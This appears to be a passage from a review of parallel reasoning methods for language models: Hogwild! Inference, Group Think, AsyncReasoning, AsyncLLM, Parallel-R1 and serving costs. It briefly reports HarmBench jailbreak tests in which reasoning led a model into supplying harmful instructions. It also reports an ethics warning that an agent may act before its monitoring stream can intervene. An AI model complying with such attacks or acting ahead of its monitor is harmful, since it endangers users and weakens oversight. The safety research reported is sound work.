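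Higher scores don't necessarily mean better mathematics. Rodionov and colleagues illustrate the scale with two invented conversations about a cube with a 1 at one corner and 0 at the other seven. A move adds 1 to both ends of an edge, and the workers must decide whether all eight numbers can become equal. They can't, because the total starts odd and every move adds 2, so it stays odd, while eight equal whole numbers have an even total. The workers give this proof in both conversations, but one conversation is rated 2 and the other 4. In the higher-rated one, they propose a division of labour, respond to each other's points and congratulate each other on their teamwork. A judge that credits such talk may overrate workers who discuss collaboration more than they practise it.

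Rodionov and colleagues also scored 100 LIMO transcripts by hand. Their scores had a correlation of about 0.34 with GPT-4o's, which is very unlikely to be chance, but one set of scores accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. Averaging three ratings can reduce random differences, but it can't remove a consistent preference in GPT-4o's scoring. All 100 transcripts came from token-wise runs, so the check doesn't establish whether people would rank the three kinds of synchronization in the same order as GPT-4o did. Rodionov and colleagues list the reliance on a proprietary judge as a limitation because it may prevent others from reproducing the scores.

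## Related and later work on copies that read each other's thoughts

### Group Think

In May 2025, a month after the first version of the Hogwild! paper, Hsu, Buffelli and colleagues (2025) at MediaTek Research proposed nearly the same idea in *Group Think*. They also ran several copies of one model at once and let each copy attend to the others' tokens as they appeared. They call the copies thinkers and describe Hogwild! Inference as concurrent, complementary work.

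The two methods differ mainly in how they assign positions. Group Think reserves a fixed range for each thinker. In one example, the prompt ends at position 100, and each thinker has a ten-token heading and room for 50 tokens of text. Thinker 1 therefore writes at positions 111 to 160 and thinker 2 at 171 to 220, and every forward pass adds a token to each range. Positions never change, so there is nothing to rotate, and a data centre can process the thinkers with ordinary attention software in the same batch as other requests. (A second version, for personal devices, puts each thinker's own text after space reserved for the others.)

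With fixed ranges, a thinker may have to attend to tokens ahead of its own position, which a model trained on ordinary text has never done. For example, when thinker 1 writes its second token at position 112, thinker 2's first token is at position 171, 59 places ahead. Cesa, Hehn and colleagues (2026) point out this weakness in *LaneRoPE*, a paper from Qualcomm, and add that Hogwild! Inference avoids it by reordering the text for each worker, which requires custom attention software.

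Hsu and colleagues measured how much of a task the group completed after a given number of tokens per thinker. In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B had to list items such as 100 male names, and the score was the number of distinct items divided by the number requested. At first, N thinkers filled the list almost N times as fast as one, but the advantage shrank as the list neared completion. The thinkers were prompted only to avoid duplicates, yet they began to specialise, for instance in ancient Greek and Roman names or in Chinese and Japanese ones.

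The second test used Llama 3.3 70B to compute the shortest paths between all pairs of points in five-point networks. Four thinkers took about half as long as one. In the third, Llama 3.1 8B wrote programs with several parts, and GPT-4.1 judged how many parts were correct. A single chain of reasoning stopped improving far short of a complete program, while groups of four or more thinkers came close to completing it.

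Hsu and colleagues also compared Group Think with the same number of copies working independently. At small budgets the two methods did about equally well, because Group Think's copies used some of their tokens to coordinate. With more copies or longer budgets, the independent copies repeated each other more and fell further behind.

These results corroborate the basic observation behind Hogwild! Inference, that copies with no training in collaboration read each other's unfinished text and avoid duplicating it. They come from a separate team that used different models and a different position scheme. The evidence is weaker for difficult reasoning, because all three tasks have parts that are visible from the start, as in the bundles of GSM8K questions. The score also counts a part wherever it appears in the group's text, whether or not the thinkers reach a final answer. Hsu and colleagues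 measured time in tokens per thinker, not in seconds.

### Thinking and answering at the same time

Query rotation also works when the copies have different jobs. In December 2025, Yakushev and colleagues used it in AsyncReasoning, which lets a model write its answer while it is still thinking. They had voice assistants in mind, since users may otherwise hear nothing for minutes after asking a question.

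One copy, the thinker, writes private reasoning, and another, the writer, produces the public answer. In the writer's view, the thoughts come before the answer, as in an ordinary reply. In the thinker's view, the answer so far comes first, as if from an earlier turn of the conversation, followed by the thoughts. Both views use the same stored keys and values.

To keep the writer from getting ahead of the thinker, the software regularly prompts the model to judge whether its thoughts are sufficient for the next paragraph or formula. It does this at the end of every paragraph of thought, or after 20 tokens if that comes sooner. It compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token, and if "no" is more likely, the writer pauses until a later check gives "yes". The software then hides the question from the model. In Hogwild! Inference, by contrast, the question about redundant work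 stays in the text, and the worker need not act on its reply.

Yakushev and colleagues report a wait of five seconds or less for the first answer token and a reduction of up to 12 times in total delay. Total delay is all the time a speech synthesiser has no text to speak. Individual results vary more than these figures suggest, as the tests on AIME 2025 show.

| AIME 2025 | Accuracy, thinking first | Accuracy, AsyncReasoning | Accuracy, little or no thinking | Delay, thinking first | Delay, AsyncReasoning | First token, AsyncReasoning |
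|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 53% | 49% | 20% | 1,915 s | 486 s | 5.4 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67% | 62% | 39% | 1,814 s | 5.2 s | 5.2 s |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 68% | 68% | 53% | 5,348 s | 501 s | 9.1 s |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62% | 59% | 36% | 524 s | 148 s | 24.2 s |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77% | 66% | 51% | 327 s | 167 s | 24.6 s |

The delay fell by half for GPT-OSS-120B and by a factor of about 350 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Accuracy stayed well above what a model gets with little or no thinking, though GPT-OSS-120B scored 11 points lower than when it thought first. Very small models also lost accuracy, often because the writer gave an answer before the thinker had one. On spoken arithmetic problems, Qwen3-0.6B scored 70% when it thought first, 66% with AsyncReasoning and 57% without thinking.

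The same pause can stop a harmful answer. Yakushev and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B 200 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and attempts to get around a model's refusals. They had GPT-4o judge whether the replies contained usable instructions.

| Qwen3-32B on HarmBench | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No thinking | 6.5% |
| Thinking first | 12.5% |
| Thinking first, with safety prompt | 0.0% |
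| AsyncReasoning | 10.0% |
| AsyncReasoning, with safety prompt | 0.5% |

Without the safety prompt, thinking made the model easier to attack, because it sometimes reasoned its way into helping. Most of the protection came from the prompt, which instructs the thinker to check the request before the writer responds. With that prompt, AsyncReasoning let through one harmful reply in 200. It shortened the median wait for the first token from 32.3 to 22.2 seconds, and the total delay from 45.3 to 35.0 seconds. Users with harmless requests therefore still wait for much of the safety check, and pausing the writer can't take back anything it has already sent.

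### From two streams to many

*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, September 2026) turned these methods into a general framework, AsyncLLM. A developer defines any number of text streams. Each stream writes to one cache block and has a view, which is an ordered list of the blocks it can attend to. A Hogwild! worker and AsyncReasoning's writer are both streams of this kind. A view can leave out a block, so one stream can summarise another's reasoning without the summary being in the reasoning stream's view.

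Query rotation alone isn't enough for many recent models, which replace some of their attention layers with linear attention. Such a layer doesn't keep a key and value for each token. It keeps one matrix S of fixed size and updates it with every new token:

S′ = SA + B,

where S′ is the updated matrix, and A and B depend on the new token. The order of the text is built into S, so the software can't rearrange it by rotating a query. But two updates in a row, the first with A₁ and B₁ and the second with A₂ and B₂, give

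S″ = S(A₁A₂) + (B₁A₂ + B₂),

which has the same form as a single update. AsyncLLM can therefore reduce a whole block to a single pair (A, B). If block L comes before block R, their combined pair is

(A_L A_R, B_L A_R + B_R).

With ordinary numbers in place of matrices, suppose L halves the state and adds 1, while R multiplies it by 0.8 and adds 2. L followed by R gives 0.4S + 2.8, but R followed by L gives 0.4S + 2. Two streams can therefore read the same blocks in different orders by combining the stored pairs in those orders. The work depends on the number of blocks, not the number of tokens in them.

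Images need another correction, because their tokens have a row and a column as well as a position in time. AsyncLLM rotates queries only along the time dimension. Many image tokens share the same time position, so AsyncLLM records how much time each block covers instead of inferring it from the number of tokens.

Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues find that models can use such a shared cache even though no sequential run could have produced it. In *RelayCaching*, Geng, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide related evidence from agents that work in turn. They compared the cache entries a model makes while writing a passage with those it makes when it rereads the passage in a new context. The keys were almost the same, while the values differed more in direction, mainly in the middle layers and for a small number of tokens. When the model computed entries without any preceding context, their values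 were the wrong size. The comparison supports reusing the cache entries for text that a model wrote in context, though Geng and colleagues did not study copies writing simultaneously.

One AsyncLLM test used 34 monitoring tasks from DevOps-Gym, in which an agent reads a running system's logs to identify faults such as memory leaks. In the AsyncLLM agent, one stream quickly checks whether new log lines deserve attention while another reasons in the background. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues compared it with three sequential agents running the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

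| Agent | Accuracy | Forward passes | Share of events before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, answers at the end | 61.76% | 8,452 | 100% |
| Sequential, may answer early | 47.06% | 6,641 | 58.71% |
| Sequential, may skip log lines | 26.47% | 3,686 | 65.86% |
| AsyncLLM | 55.88% | 3,837 | 55.49% |

AsyncLLM solved 19 of 34 tasks, using less than half as many consecutive passes as the most accurate sequential agent, which solved 21. A difference of two tasks in 34 is well within chance. AsyncLLM saves more time than computation, because it had about two streams active on average and a pass that extends both counts as one.

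The result also depends on the prompt. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at first reasoned at length about irrelevant problems, fell behind the logs and scored below 10%. A paragraph with instructions to consider only resource use and keep reasoning short was then added to the prompt for every agent in the comparison.

In their ethics statement, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues warn that an agent may take a harmful action before a slower monitoring stream can intervene. AsyncReasoning's safety test dealt with text that the software could hold back, but an agent that controls a computer may delete a file before its monitor flags the action. They recommend guardrails, sandboxing and checks on actions before they take effect. They also experimented with agents that write their own streams, and ran these agents in a sandbox with strict limits on files and tools.

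### Models trained to reason in parallel

Hogwild! Inference and the methods derived from it rely on abilities that models already have. Other researchers train models to reason in parallel. In *Parallel-R1* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a tag when it reaches a difficult point, and the software starts several reasoning paths. When all the paths are complete, the model summarises them and continues.

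Zheng and colleagues argue for training because models have seen almost no parallel thinking in ordinary text. With a detailed prompt, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model produced correctly formatted parallel solutions for 83.7% of GSM8K problems but for none of a harder set. They therefore first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate the easy examples, then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to easy problems and later to harder ones. The trained model averaged 48.9% on four maths benchmarks, compared with 45.1% for reinforcement learning without parallel thinking and 36.0% for imitation alone.

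When the reward depended only on correct answers, one version of the model used parallel thinking in 13.6% of its solutions. Directly rewarding parallel thinking raised this to 80.3% but lowered accuracy on AMC 2023, another school competition, from 69.7% to 59.4%. During training, the model also began to use parallel paths later in its solutions to check an answer it already had, much as Alice and Bob did with their square root.

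Zheng and colleagues criticise Hogwild! Inference and Group Think for high running costs and for exchanging thoughts at fixed intervals, regardless of the state of the reasoning. The second objection is only partly fair. Hogwild! Inference does use a fixed number of workers and runs them in parallel even when a problem can't be divided, but the workers can read each other's text after every token and decide when to react. The prompts' failure on harder problems isn't evidence against Hogwild! Inference, because its workers need no special tags. Zheng and colleagues compared their model with versions trained in other ways, not with Hogwild! Inference, and measured accuracy but not speed.

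In *Parason*, a successor from August 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained models that ran about 1.7 times as fast on average on maths benchmarks including AIME 2024 and 2025, with competitive accuracy. They distinguish subtasks, which are all necessary for the answer, from trials, which are alternative attempts. When DeepSeek-V4 worked on 100 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of questions, trials made up 65.5% of the steps that could run in parallel. Trials had a larger share on these problems than on easier maths for every model they examined.

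If most parallel work on hard problems consists of competing attempts rather than divided labour, one success can make the other attempts unnecessary. A Hogwild! worker can read the successful attempt and stop, while Parason's branches run independently until the software joins their results. *ParaThinker* (2025) simply stops all paths as soon as one finishes, and the model writes its final answer from their joined caches.

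The argument for avoiding training is mostly practical, since developers can use a new model as soon as it comes out, without preparing data. Yakushev and colleagues add that a model trained to respond in real time on a fast GPU may be too slow on another and need retraining. But the smallest models did poorly with both Hogwild! Inference and AsyncReasoning, and training is the obvious remedy.

*LaneRoPE* combines the two approaches. It gives every token a second rotation that depends on which copy wrote it. The extra rotations cancel for two tokens from the same copy, so the model works as before. For tokens from different copies, they indicate how far apart the copies are in a fixed order. Cesa and colleagues created training examples by having a Qwen3 model play two to four assistants in turn, and kept 4,797 conversations in which the assistants interacted and every one was right. Fine-tuning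 increases the parameter count by less than 0.5%. They report higher accuracy when each copy's text is limited in length.

Copies can also share findings as text. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Share More, Search Less*, had a model extract short findings from its parallel attempts, remove duplicates and add the rest to every attempt's prompt. Their tests suggest that accuracy depends on when sharing starts. With 64 attempts by a 4-billion-parameter model on problems from the 2024 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, sharing almost from the start gave 53.05% accuracy. Waiting until new findings had slowed to 40% of their initial rate gave 58.35%, but waiting until 30% gave 53.94%. Early sharing may lead attempts to converge before they have explored enough. This could also happen with Hogwild! workers, which share from their first token.

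### When other users pay for the extra tokens

Extra streams slow each other down even when nobody else is using the chip. On an NVIDIA H200, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model running in AsyncLLM generated 106 tokens per second with one stream, a combined 192 with two and a combined 552 with eight. Each stream was therefore about 9% slower with two running, and about 35% slower with eight, than a stream running alone.

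On a busy server, this slowdown affects all users. *Pacing Branch Parallelism in LLM Serving* (Gandhi, Hari and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that split into several branches. A request with five branches gets up to five tokens from a pass, while an ordinary request in the same batch waits just as long for one. In the paper's simulated traffic, running every branch immediately sometimes lengthened a pass by more than 150 milliseconds, when the target was 50 milliseconds per token. The server produced more tokens overall, but fewer than half of the requests met their targets. Requests started to miss targets even when only one in ten could split.

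Gandhi and colleagues' solution, PACE, first gives every request one token per pass and then adds branches if there is time. If the most urgent request needs its next token in 50 milliseconds and the basic pass takes 30, PACE may use 80% of the remaining 20, so the pass can last up to 46 milliseconds. On Qwen3-32B, 99% of requests met their targets, and the server delivered 1.77 times as much output on time as without branches.

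PACE can't be applied unchanged to Hogwild! Inference. PACE can postpone a branch without affecting the answer because its branches never read each other. In Hogwild! Inference, if a server paused Bob for ten passes, Alice would have less of his text to read and might write something different. A provider could still limit the number of workers when traffic is heavy, but that would change how the group reasons as well as its speed. He and colleagues expect the room for extra tokens to grow on future chips if arithmetic speed keeps increasing faster than memory bandwidth.

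### Citation and replication

Two later papers, AsyncReasoning and AsyncLLM, show that the query rotation Rodionov and colleagues used in Hogwild! Inference also works in new software and with other models. This confirmation isn't independent, because Yakushev is an author of all three papers. Neither later paper repeats the comparison of one and two workers on LIMO or OlympiadBench.

Group Think is independent work, but Hsu and colleagues tested their own method. Wang, Lin and colleagues chose a different method of passing information between attempts as their closest comparison. *Second Thought* (2026) mentions Hogwild! Inference and Group Think only as related work that relaxes the isolation between branches. In the same passage, it describes parallel reasoning in general as needing an explicit merge and having to wait for the slowest branch. That description fits PASTA but not Hogwild!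 Inference, whose workers add finished steps directly to a common history and keep writing.
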